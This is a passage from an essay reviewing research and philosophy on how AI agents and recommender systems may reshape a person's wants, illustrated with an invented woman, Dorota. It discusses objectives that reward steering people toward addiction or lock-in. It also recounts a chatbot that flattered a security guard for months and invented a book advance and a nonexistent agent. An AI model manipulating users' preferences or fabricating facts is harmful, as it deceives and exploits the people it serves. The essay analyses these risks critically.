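An agent that serves only Dorota's starting wants can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because each year of poetry is a success by the standard of his original ambition, even though he now rates each one at −10. Its plan would be the same if he rated them at −1,000.

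An agent can also fail in the opposite way, through *lock-in*, by entrenching what a person wanted at one time. Suppose Bob is already a believer when he starts using the system. Under the initial objective, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Asking him again every year what he wants might not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will say he wants to stay one. Dorota's agent could cause a milder form of lock-in. If its record of her came mainly from the warehouse, it might keep suggesting logistics courses, and each course she took would reinforce that record.

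### How far ahead the system plans

Designers can also choose the system's horizon, the number of steps ahead that it plans. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of lengthening it. One is that more kinds of influence become possible, because a system that plans two steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten. Another is that influence becomes more worthwhile. Converting Bob lowers the reward by 100 at the first step, and under the real-time objective the conversion yields a net gain only if the system counts at least three steps.

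The remaining effect works the other way, since a longer horizon can reveal delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now but later makes people trust the recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a horizon long enough to make clickbait unattractive may also let the system learn how to make people addicted.

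Suppose a platform picks each video separately, choosing the one predicted to lead to the longest session, and keeps retraining its software on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a system ends up behaving like one that plans the whole session.

They also prove a theorem about very long horizons. It covers a person with two possible states, where the system can move them from the original state to the new one and nothing can move them back. It assumes that the effects of the system's actions aren't random. If the person's average rating per step can be higher in the new state than the best average possible without the change, a system that maximizes real-time ratings will always make the change when its horizon is long enough. Even a small gain at every later step will eventually outweigh any ratings lost in making the change. Companies hope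 people will keep their agents for years, so this result is more worrying for agents than for an app that plans one evening of videos.

### Ten years of cello

The objectives can disagree even when nobody ends up miserable or deluded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent plans Dorota's next ten years and can steer her toward the cello, steer her toward watching shows, or do nothing. Everyone rates a year in which the agent does nothing at 4. As a beginner, Dorota rates each of the first two years of practice at 1, each later year of skilled playing at 7, and a year of shows at 3.

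After two years of cello, she becomes a cellist, who rates every year of cello at 8, including the scratchy early ones, and a year of shows at 2. After one year of shows, she becomes a viewer, who rates a year of shows at 9 and a year of cello at 1.

Ten years of cello have a real-time total of 66, with 2 from the beginner and 64 (8 × 8) from the cellist. Ten years of shows total 84, with 3 from the beginner and 81 (9 × 9) from the viewer. The table also includes a mixed plan.

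| Total over ten years | Cello | Shows | Nothing | Six years of cello, then four of shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 66 | 84 | 40 | 63 |
| Final self | 80 | 90 | 40 | 42 |
| Beginner (initial objective) | 58 | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Cellist | 80 | 20 | 40 | 56 |
| Viewer | 10 | 90 | 40 | 42 |

An agent that maximizes either the real-time or the final total will give Dorota ten years of television. She will be content, and at the end she will say it was the right choice. But of the three simple plans, it is the one she likes least now. An agent that follows the beginner's ratings will give her the cello.

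Among the simple plans, only doing nothing passes the test of unambiguous desirability. The beginner and the cellist both rate ten years of shows below doing nothing. The viewer rates the cello at 10 and doing nothing at 40, which rules out the cello as well. It seems strange that the viewer's rating can rule out a plan under which Dorota would never become a viewer.

The mixed plan does pass, because all three selves rate it above 40. ParetoUD would therefore reject doing nothing in this example. But the compromise is odd, because the agent spends six years making Dorota a cellist and then draws her away from the cello. Putting the four years of shows first would leave the three selves' totals unchanged, although most people would consider that a very different life.

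The result also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Over two years, shows have a real-time total of 12, compared with 8 for doing nothing and 2 for the cello. The cello overtakes doing nothing only in the fourth year, by 18 to 16. An agent that planned two or three years ahead would therefore have a reason to influence Dorota, but only toward shows. The feed has the same bias toward what is easy to start, on a smaller scale.

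Small changes in the ratings can also reverse the results. If the viewer rated shows at 6 instead of 9, the cello would have the higher real-time total, 66 to 57, and nobody knows whether a viewer's 9 means the same as a cellist's 8. Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which both of a person's selves would rather the system did nothing, but a system that maximizes real-time ratings still influences the person because the influenced self rates everything higher.

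The beginner's total depends most on Dorota's least reliable initial rating, the 7 she gives skilled playing before she can hear what a cellist hears. Had she guessed 4, the cello would total 34, and an agent that followed her ratings would do nothing. Her 7 might also be too high. If she turned out like Derek and rated each skilled year at −10, the beginner's total would still be 58, but the real-time total would fall to −78.

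The rating for doing nothing is especially important for people without jobs. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the test lets the system push Taylor toward either career. Similarly, if an empty year for Dorota rated 1 instead of 4, doing nothing for ten years would total 10, and both the cello and the television shows would pass. So although the test is very cautious, it permits almost anything for someone whose days are empty.

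### Limits on how wants may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that any system people use for long will shape what they want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to avoid it. They expect that ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing. Their prediction seems a little too harsh, given Taylor's case.

Their first change is to divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Dorota can want to stay on the sofa, intend to practice on Thursday, think of herself as musical and value skill, all at once. The single ratings in the cello example hide these differences. A viewer who gives shows a 9 may be expressing only her short-term wants.

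The framework itself comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering something that changes over time. It keeps track of the world x, the person's layered preferences θ and her beliefs b. The AI takes an action a within an interaction structure m, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions. Together these determine how likely each possible next state is:

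(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Separating a from m helps to show who is responsible for what. The software may have learned to suggest the library group, but a designer decided that Dorota would see one suggestion and not the whole list. The system then tries to increase her well-being, as best it can estimate it, using only policies that meet five conditions:

- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over time, stays below a ceiling.
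- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she doesn't strongly prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences don't move too far from a baseline, either in total or at any one step.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind her preferences don't grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

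Some of these would help Dorota. If she believes that adults can't learn an instrument, her agent may correct her. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken beliefs changed the students' preferences about education. Keeping options open is also a reason to try the cello first. In the illustration, she is still a beginner after a year of practice and can easily stop, but a year of shows makes her a viewer.

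The earlier dilemma also arises for the other conditions. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's judgment at the end, and the viewer fully endorses her ten years of shows. The Dorota whom the agent left alone has regrets, because she ends with 40 and can see that the cello would have given her 58. On its own, reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective.

Bounded influence could prevent this, but it depends on a baseline and a limit. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and designers measure change by adding up the differences in Dorota's ratings. The cellist then differs from the beginner by 9 points, and the viewer differs from the beginner by 12, so a limit of 10 would allow the cello and prevent the shows. But there is no particular reason to choose 10, and the size of a change doesn't show whether it was good. If Dorota came to love the cello even more,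 she would exceed the limit.

The baseline is even harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that designers of educational systems could use a human tutor as the baseline. A good cello teacher might have turned Dorota into a cellist anyway, so by that standard the agent has hardly influenced her. If the baseline is the feed she would otherwise have watched every evening, her watching shows counts as no influence and her playing the cello counts as a great deal.

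Inner coherence would count against the shows if Dorota still felt that she ought to be playing the cello. But her first years of cello would also involve a lot of conflict, because her fingers hurt and she is tempted to rest instead. Kanwal and Tran want practical goals to give way to deeper commitments when the two clash. But their formula measures only the amount of disagreement, which an agent could also reduce by persuading Dorota that music never mattered to her.

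Together, the conditions rule out more harmful plans than any one of them would alone, but they don't fully escape the dilemma. Strict limits lead back to doing nothing, and loose ones let the viewer's contentment justify whatever produced it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this. They leave the limits, the baseline and the measures of distance unspecified, and they note that comparison with doing nothing is inadequate for someone whose present course involves addiction or violence. Their framework is useful mainly because it requires designers to state these choices, so that other people can dispute them.

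Dorota could set the limits herself, but her later self might disagree with them. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it locks in her earlier wants, but if it agrees, the limit was worth very little. A television limit that the viewer could lift at any time would have the same problem.

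### What the models assume away

In the dynamic-reward model, the system knows every self that a person could become and how each action would change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the dilemma remains even with perfect knowledge. They are right, but a real agent would also make mistakes about the person. They suggest that a system could learn how wants develop by studying many people, assuming that people in the same state change in the same way. Dorota's agent would need data on others who took up the cello in their forties, including those who gave up.

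Such data are scarce. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that alignment research has mostly looked for risks that are visible at a single point in time. The controlled studies of repeated chatbot use they describe lasted three to twelve weeks, while Dorota, in the illustration, needs two years to become a cellist.

The inaction baseline is also less neutral than it sounds. When Dorota's agent does nothing, her video app still ranks clips and her sister still calls, so other influences shape what she wants. Once she has had an agent for ten years, nobody could say with any confidence what she would have wanted without it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is difficult to define in practice, and advise extra caution where it is especially hard to define.

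The models also each represent only one person. How much Dorota enjoys the cello will depend on whether the Thursday group keeps meeting, which may depend on what other members' agents suggest to them. Kanwal and Tran expect the problem to be harder when people's preferences develop together.

The designers in these models also all mean well. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out profit to show that good intentions aren't enough. A company that sold both agents and shows would have a further reason to turn people into viewers.

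Every model here also starts from a list of possible actions that somebody has already drawn up. Dorota's agent could choose between the cello, shows and nothing. The eel count wasn't on the list, so none of her possible selves could rate it, and no test could reveal that it was missing. An agent that decides what goes on the list may influence her more than one that chooses from it. The condition about keeping options open comes closest to covering this kind of influence, but Kanwal and Tran state it only in words.

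## Philosophical arguments about who may shape a person's aims

An instruction to serve Dorota's preferences works well when she wants the cheapest cello rental in town, but it gives an agent little guidance when she asks what to do with her year, because she has few preferences about that yet and will form most of them as the year goes on. Hausman points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) that behavioral economists have found that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives even in ordinary choices.

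Carroll and colleagues' models showed that neither a person's past wants nor her later approval is a safe guide. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, report that several critics consider this a serious obstacle to steering people for their own good. Philosophers have approached the problem differently, asking what people are doing when they take up a pursuit they can't yet judge, and how far anyone else may influence them.

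### Taking up what one cannot yet judge

Callard's standard example is someone who signs up for a music appreciation class. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she asks why anyone would do that. The obvious reason is the value of music, but a person who needs the class presumably doesn't see that value yet. Callard answers that people can act on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value they only partly grasp. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes someone acting on such a reason as aware that her appreciation is defective and keen to improve it. On this account, Dorota's Thursday evenings are rational even if she can't explain what she is after.

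Agents seem better suited to helping with what Callard calls self-cultivation, in which a person acquires skills or habits that serve values she already has, than with aspiration, in which she acquires new values. If Dorota took a course in route planning because she likes being good at logistics, an agent would learn most of what it needed from her old messages. Callard argues in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* that an aspirant's change in values has to be her own work. An agent that supplied all the motivation might leave Dorota too little of that work to do herself.

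It is hard to say how much help is too much, partly because aspiration has no single moment of decision. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, explains that people who decide to become parents have usually first imagined the life and watched other people's children, in fits and starts. The decision is one step in a longer change. Dorota's yes on a Monday is likewise a small part of becoming a cellist, and her agent can encourage her or leave her alone on hundreds of later evenings.

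Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no actual desire to engage in them. It argues that her account doesn't allow for people who get deeper into something simply because it interests them. Dorota seems to be one of them, because she has wanted to play since a school concert. This helps the agent's designers, because interest leaves evidence that an agent can use, such as a message to a sister.

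The philosopher L. A. Paul is more pessimistic about what anyone can know in advance. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on transformative experience, a person has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and love it, but they say she can't know what it is like until she is one. Their enthusiasm is also suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul's real-life example is having a first child, which teaches parents something they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they care about. She suggests people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they will become.

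In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply that people can estimate the value of such an experience without having had it. If so, an agent with records of thousands of adult beginners might have useful evidence that Dorota lacks. Paul accepts that evidence about other people helps, but thinks a choice based on it alone leaves out what the chooser most wants to know, which is what the life would be like for them. The cello is also a milder case than having a child or becoming a vampire, because Dorota can rent one for a month and give it back.

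In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways of entering a new life, which she called opting, converting and drifting. Suppose that three of Dorota's neighbors end up keeping bees. Marek *opted* when he sold his apartment to buy land and hives, knowing that he would rarely see his nieces again. Ines *converted* when she fell in love with a beekeeper and within a month cared about little else. Tomas *drifted* into it. He agreed to mind some hives for a weekend, then for a summer, and four years later he owned eleven.

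Opting is transformative, irreversible and fully conscious, and the life not chosen casts a "lingering shadow" (quoted in Ben-Menahem 2020, *Changing one's mind*). Ullmann-Margalit called it "a gamble on one's future self". She thought that reasons could not fully justify it. Marek's reasons belong either to the man before the move or to the man after it, and people's deepest values work like axioms, which nothing more basic can support. Ben-Menahem answers that values don't form a deductive system, and that people revise their values when they see where those values lead, as many disillusioned communists did. This is a reason for an agent to propose small trials, since Dorota will learn more from practising scales for one winter than from reflecting beforehand.

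### The illusion of opting

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses these ideas to argue against the way AI systems now give advice. It first distinguishes opting from merely selecting an option. Dorota selects an option if she accepts one of five groups her agent found. She opts only if she also understands what she may be giving up, can question how the choice reached her, and can later make the result her own or refuse it.

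Ji then draws on Paul's point that predictions can't settle whether a life-changing pursuit will be worth it. Software can estimate the chance that Dorota will still be playing in two years, but presenting that figure confidently makes the whole future look more settled than it is. To choose well under this uncertainty, people need the ability to form, test and revise their aims, which Ji calls *meta-capacity*. The idea comes from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who argued that people learn to aspire from role models, institutions and chances to experiment, which some people have far more of than others.

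AI systems now do part of this work when they rank paths and give advice. According to Ji, they tend to produce a plan before the person has tested the aim behind it. The person accepts the plan and feels it is their own, although they have converted or drifted. This illusion of opting can occur even when the person has plenty of options. Ji concludes that designers should judge a system both by how good its recommendations are and by whether it protects people's ability to choose.

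Three requirements follow:

- *Existential honesty*: the system should admit what it can't know, which values it assumes and which alternatives it makes harder to see. Dorota's agent would tell her that it can't predict whether she will like being a cellist, and that it left out a choir and an eel count.
- *Ecological rationality*: the advice should suit the person's actual circumstances, including how many other guides she has and how well she could absorb a mistake.
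- *Counterfactual reparation*: companies and institutions should keep a record of why the system recommended a path, and help people return to the alternatives if it fails. If Dorota gives up in March, someone should still be able to tell her about the choir.

Ji's most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them for months, claimed to have negotiated an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. He printed more than five hundred pages of the chats and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. The case shows the harm of invented facts, which an honest system could avoid while still steering people. Ji's other example is a student who chose computer science just before AI reorganized entry-level coding, but the same thing could have happened to a student who followed a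 newspaper's advice. Ji describes something that could easily happen but does not measure how often it does.

### What is worse about an agent than a mother or a small town?

Parents, teachers and towns have always narrowed people's options. A child may play the violin because the school had a spare one, and a village can make some ways of living unthinkable. Ji accepts that outside influence on aspiration is unavoidable, but argues that human influences are diffuse and open to revision, whereas AI compresses them into one fast, closed path.

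This is only partly convincing. Some families are fast and closed too, and they can enforce their wishes in ways an agent can't, such as refusing to speak to someone at Christmas. Before Dorota had an agent, she went years without learning about the eel count because of her surroundings. An agent that mentioned it would give her more to choose from.

The better part of the answer is that Dorota had room to choose because her mother, her teachers and the warehouse managers all wanted different things from her. A single agent would not give her that room. Ji makes a related point about inequality, arguing that a recommendation is one input among many for a person with good advisers but can become the "dominant map of the future" for someone without them.

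A mother also has a life of her own, so her daughter can allow for her prejudices. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) notes that an AI assistant has no separate standpoint of this kind and responds as if from within the user's point of view. But its makers do have interests. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) argues that people can reason well while being nudged, but warns that designers can rely on that reasoning to lead people toward the designers' own ends. For example, Dorota might choose sensibly from a list of five groups that had all paid to be on it.

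Whether it is acceptable to shape someone's aims may depend most on how much power the influencer has. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) asks what would be wrong with a government steering people toward new aims that they later endorsed. Many liberals accept that other people help shape our aims, and consider a person autonomous if she endorses her aims on reflection. By that standard, the government has done nothing wrong. Pettigrew still objects because the influence came from a government, and the objection perhaps extends to any actor with great power over people's lives. A mother who wants a cellist in the family influences one household, but a company could give the same push to a large part of a country by changing one instruction to its AI agents.

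### How much may an agent push?

Pettigrew writes about *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that make one option more likely to be chosen without removing the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people with full information and time to think would afterwards judge that it left them better off. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that this test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever option they chose.

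Pettigrew argues that a nudge can be wrong even if the person would welcome it both before and after. In his example, a man values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If he has a child, he will value being a parent at only 12 and being childless at 8. He would welcome a nudge towards parenthood at both times, yet it would take him from a life he values highly to one he barely values. Pettigrew therefore has him weigh the values of his present and future selves together. If his present self counts three times as much, becoming a parent scores 99 (¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12) and staying childless, which leaves his values unchanged, scores 120, so nobody should nudge him to have a child.

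This test works well for the reluctant father but less well for Dorota. In the earlier illustration, her present self rates ten years of television shows at 30, the viewer she would become rates them at 90, and everyone rates doing nothing at 40. With the same weights, the shows score 45. If she would otherwise do nothing, the test allows her agent to steer her toward television, and the viewer will agree that it was right to. The test would forbid this only if her present self counted more than five times as much as her future self. The cello's higher score of 63.5 doesn't rule out television, because the test compares a nudge with what she would have done anyway, not with the best nudge available.

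Most people have never decided how much their future selves should count. Pettigrew says that a nudger therefore needs strong evidence of how they would decide, which he admits is hard to get. An agent with years of someone's messages might have more of this evidence than any government, which would make the agent better qualified to nudge but also more dangerous.

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) doubts that outsiders should weigh anyone's selves at all. He proposes a moral right to decide for oneself whether to discover who one will become. In one of his cases, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid city job to teach, and his best friend considers trying to stop him. Even rational persuasion can violate the right, though strong enough reasons can outweigh it. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) adds a right to stay as one is.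 He thinks parents would wrong a seventeen-year-old by making him skip his last year of school to go to university, even if it would make him happier. An agent that talked Dorota out of the cello would conflict with Akhlaghi's right, and one that brought up the cello every Monday could conflict with Silver's.

Taken literally, these rights would also silence Dorota's sister. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reject Akhlaghi's right because it covers too many choices and too few. They keep its underlying idea that interfering in such choices, including by argument, is justified much less often than people assume. For an agent, that would probably mean suggesting the cello once, explaining why, and dropping the subject if Dorota isn't interested.

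*Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies real conversations with AI models, and its criteria offer a practical way to tell help from takeover. A change of values counts as genuine learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her. It counts as clarification if the AI helped her put into words something she already valued. These distinctions are sensible for a single conversation but harder to apply after ten years, because by then the agent may have partly shaped what feels authentic to Dorota.

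### Worthwhile pursuits and neutral curators

All of these tests leave the person to judge whether a pursuit is worthwhile. The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks meaning requires more. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a life has meaning when a person loves something worth loving and engages with it actively. In her view, someone who lives for a pet goldfish, or happily copies out *War and Peace* by hand, loves something that doesn't merit such devotion. A capable doctor who is bored by medicine does worthwhile work but doesn't love it.

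An agent built on this view would have to consider whether an activity deserves Dorota's devotion as well as whether she enjoys it. Watching a stranger strip varnish from a sideboard is a poor candidate for a life's passion, but restoring furniture is a craft with standards and useful results, so the agent could look for a workshop. It would also have to notice if she came to practice the cello out of duty. Wolf offers no theory of which activities are worthwhile and doesn't claim that anyone has special authority to decide. A philosopher can reasonably leave that question open, but software that makes one suggestion on a Monday needs some standard for choosing it.

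Many liberals think nobody in that position should rank ways of life. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and concluded that the good for this man is counting grass. Ronald Dworkin argued that governments should stay neutral, as far as possible, on what makes a life good, because citizens disagree about it and each deserves equal respect. On this view, Dorota's agent should help her count grass as readily as it helps her count eels. Wolf could answer that the two projects differ because somebody uses the eel figures and nobody uses a count of grass.

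Neutrality is a duty of states, though, and few liberals object when a friend says that life has more to offer than goldfish. An agent knows one person well, as a friend does, but a company that supplies agents to millions of people has influence closer to that of a school system. The liberal worry therefore seems stronger for the company's default settings than for a ranking that Dorota has chosen herself. If she tells her agent that she wants to do something useful, the agent is hardly imposing a view when it ranks the eels first.

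The usual reply to the liberals is that a curator can't avoid ranking. Dorota's town offers hundreds of things to do, and any short list leaves most of them out. Sorting by popularity or distance still favors some options over others, and a random list would be impartial but useless. Even an adviser that avoids recommendations can influence what people care about. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a chatbot whose instructions named no values and forbade it to advocate any or recommend an action. The conversations still shifted people's priorities toward their own interests and away from their relations with others. The shift was temporary, but a personal agent would have such conversations every week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports deliberately induced shifts in moral judgment that lasted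 14 days.

This reply defeats neutrality of effect, which Rawls himself thought impossible, but not neutrality of justification, which requires only that the reasons for a ranking not depend on one view of the good life. People with very different views of the good life could accept a reason like "It's free on Thursdays and you can quit." Such reasons still favor some lives over others, since some ways of life, such as a monk's, can't be tried in an evening. But they are much easier to defend than a company's opinion about which projects are worthwhile.

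The philosopher Joseph Raz takes a position between Wolf's and the liberals'. He imagines a man stuck for life in a pit, with enough food but only trivial choices, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. Raz argues that the man is not autonomous, because autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. An agent that followed Raz would have to notice when everything on Dorota's list was as trivial as scratching an ear. That takes some judgment of worth, but much less than a full ranking, so the agent wouldn't have to know whether cellos are better than eels.

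### When contentment is weak evidence

If a designer tries to avoid these disputes by asking people whether they are satisfied, the main objection is that people may have *adaptive preferences*, wants that have shrunk to fit what is available. Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one widow in forty described their health as ill or indifferent. Sen's explanation is that the widows, who were generally worse off, had learned to expect very little.

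Dorota has enough to eat, and her case would also differ from the fox's in what she knows. The fox saw the grapes and talked himself out of wanting them, but Dorota never saw the eel count, so she has no such wish to give up. Her contentment would come from ignorance rather than resignation, and it might be even more stable, because no old wish would remain to trouble her. Schiller and colleagues see a risk of lock-in here too, because stable preferences make people easier for an assistant to predict.

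The longer an agent curates a person's projects, therefore, the weaker her satisfaction is as evidence that it serves her well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents serve people well and half narrow their lives, and that 90% of the well-served say they are satisfied. In the first month, people with narrowed lives still remember what they used to do, and only 40% of them say they are satisfied. If Dorota says she is satisfied, the chance that her agent serves her well rises from 50% to 69%. After ten years, 85% of people with narrowed lives might say they are satisfied, and the same answer would raise the chance only to 51%.

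Showing her the alternatives would help a little, but a brief look at the eel count, like a first cello lesson, is not a fair test. A season away from the agent, or a comparison with similar people who never had one, would be better evidence.

The idea of adaptive preferences can also be used too freely, because almost everyone's wants adapt. If a runner injures her knee and comes to love swimming, it would be rude and wrong to call her deluded. Elster distinguished changes that happen without a person's awareness from those she brings about on purpose. Dorota's contentment after ten years would be poor evidence that her agent had served her well, but no evidence that it had served her badly.

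### If a machine could do it better, or choose it better

Even if the agent helps Dorota find a worthwhile pursuit that she loves, a machine could probably do that better than she could, too. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people no longer need to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which much of their leisure also loses its purpose. If a drug gave the benefits of exercise, people would have less reason to go to the gym. They would also have less reason to go shopping if software could predict their tastes better than they could.

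In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the loss of most jobs because he thinks work is bad for people, but he worries that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world. One future he defends is built largely around games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still play chess because they want to play it themselves.

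These arguments affect Dorota's options differently. Recordings of great cellists have been available all her life, so a robot that played better than she does would change very little. The eel count is more vulnerable. If sensors in the river counted every eel, the volunteers would still have the cold mornings and each other, but nobody would need their figures. An agent that followed Wolf would have ranked the count highly for its usefulness, which automation would remove. Bostrom points out that some purposes survive automation because they depend on who does the thing. For example, a birthday song from Dorota to her sister has to be written by Dorota, even if a machine can write a better one.

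An agent that chooses better than a person is a harder case than one that plays better. It might eventually predict more accurately than Dorota could which pursuits she would still love in ten years. By Bostrom's reasoning about shopping, her own deliberation would be a hobby at best. Schiller and colleagues fear that very good predictions would also take away people's sense that many futures are open to them. But a suggestion from outside needn't spoil a pursuit, and the child with the school's spare violin may still come to love playing it. Whether people feel that such goals are their own is a question for experiments.

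Akhlaghi's view suggests a reason for Dorota to keep choosing for herself even if she chooses badly. He values deciding for oneself because it makes a person partly the author of who she becomes, and a more accurate choice made for her can't replace that. Deciding for oneself can be risky in a working life, since a bad choice of career may cost years of wages. Dorota has a dividend and a rented cello, so if she chooses badly she loses one winter.

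## Controlled experiments on feeds, AI-written goals and AI life advice

The main result of an experiment from early 2026 was that AI-written goals were better worded than people's own, but people did less about them. The same would probably be true for Dorota if her agent wrote the goals for her free year. The experiment is the most direct evidence so far on whether people feel that a suggested goal is their own. Other researchers have re-ranked people's feeds, given them chatbot advice about health, careers and relationships, and sent them daily exercise videos with their own face on a fitter body.

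Most of these studies assigned people to groups at random, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the AI-written goals and not from the kind of person who asks an AI for them. But only one of these studies lasted longer than about a month.

### Feeds that rank by what people want to want

Feeds mostly rank by revealed preference, so an obvious experiment is to rank by considered preference instead. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained software to predict both answers from a person's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people each got one recommended article, either the one the software predicted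 they would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one.

The two predictions produced different recommendations for 2,504 people. Of those who got the "actual" recommendation, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who got the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read their recommended article, whatever they had chosen. On seven-point scales, readers of the "actual" articles enjoyed them more (4.02 against 3.52), but readers of the "ideal" articles felt better off afterward (3.91 against 3.20) and thought their time better spent (4.26 against 3.87). They would also have paid about a fifth more for the service.

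This is good evidence that clicks and considered preferences can favor different things, as with Dorota's varnish videos and her cello. The benefit was modest, though, since 3.91 is just below the middle of the scale. Some of it may also come from people giving the answer they think they should. The "ideal" software was more likely to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend a paternity scandal, and few people like to report that gossip improved their lives.

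In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used data from February 2023 to compare the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the user's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.) Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked.

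Milli and colleagues also assembled a third timeline from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with what the user already thought. Nobody used this timeline, so its effects are unknown. Still, the result suggests that an agent could narrow Dorota's options simply by asking her what she likes and following her answers.

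More recent work lets people say directly what they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that weights tweets by the user's answers to a survey about values. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) let users type requests in plain language, and add how well each item fits the request to the usual scoring formula. In their test, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes with ordinary filters and eight with filters plus typed requests. With typed requests, users found it much easier to express what they wanted (6.2 against 3.2 out of 7) and were more satisfied with the films they got (5.7 against 4.9).

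The users marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting when they could type requests and 14% when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that typed requests don't reduce engagement, but 19 film enthusiasts are too few to establish that. One of them made her request vague on purpose because she didn't want exactly what she asked for, which is a sensible approach for anyone who can't yet describe what they aspire to.

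In the longest trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American adults for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The 9,386 participants either kept the ordinary ranking or got one of five alternatives, which favored things like constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They changed daily use of each platform by less than half a minute and had no detectable effect on well-being.

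These rankings didn't follow users' own considered preferences, so the trial can't show whether following those preferences for six months would help. It does give a reason to doubt that re-ranking a feed will quickly change how people feel about their lives. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual posts on their phones. An agent that also handled Dorota's messages, calendar and purchases would control far more of what she encounters.

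### Better goals that people do less about

Psychological ownership of a goal is the feeling that it is one's own. In the theory most researchers use, this feeling grows when people control something, put effort into it and know it closely. Writing a goal involves all three. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI writes the goal.

The researchers recruited 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, answering questions that avoided the subject of goals. Half then read a short explanation of the SMART criteria (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The others received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word so that both groups did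 some typing.

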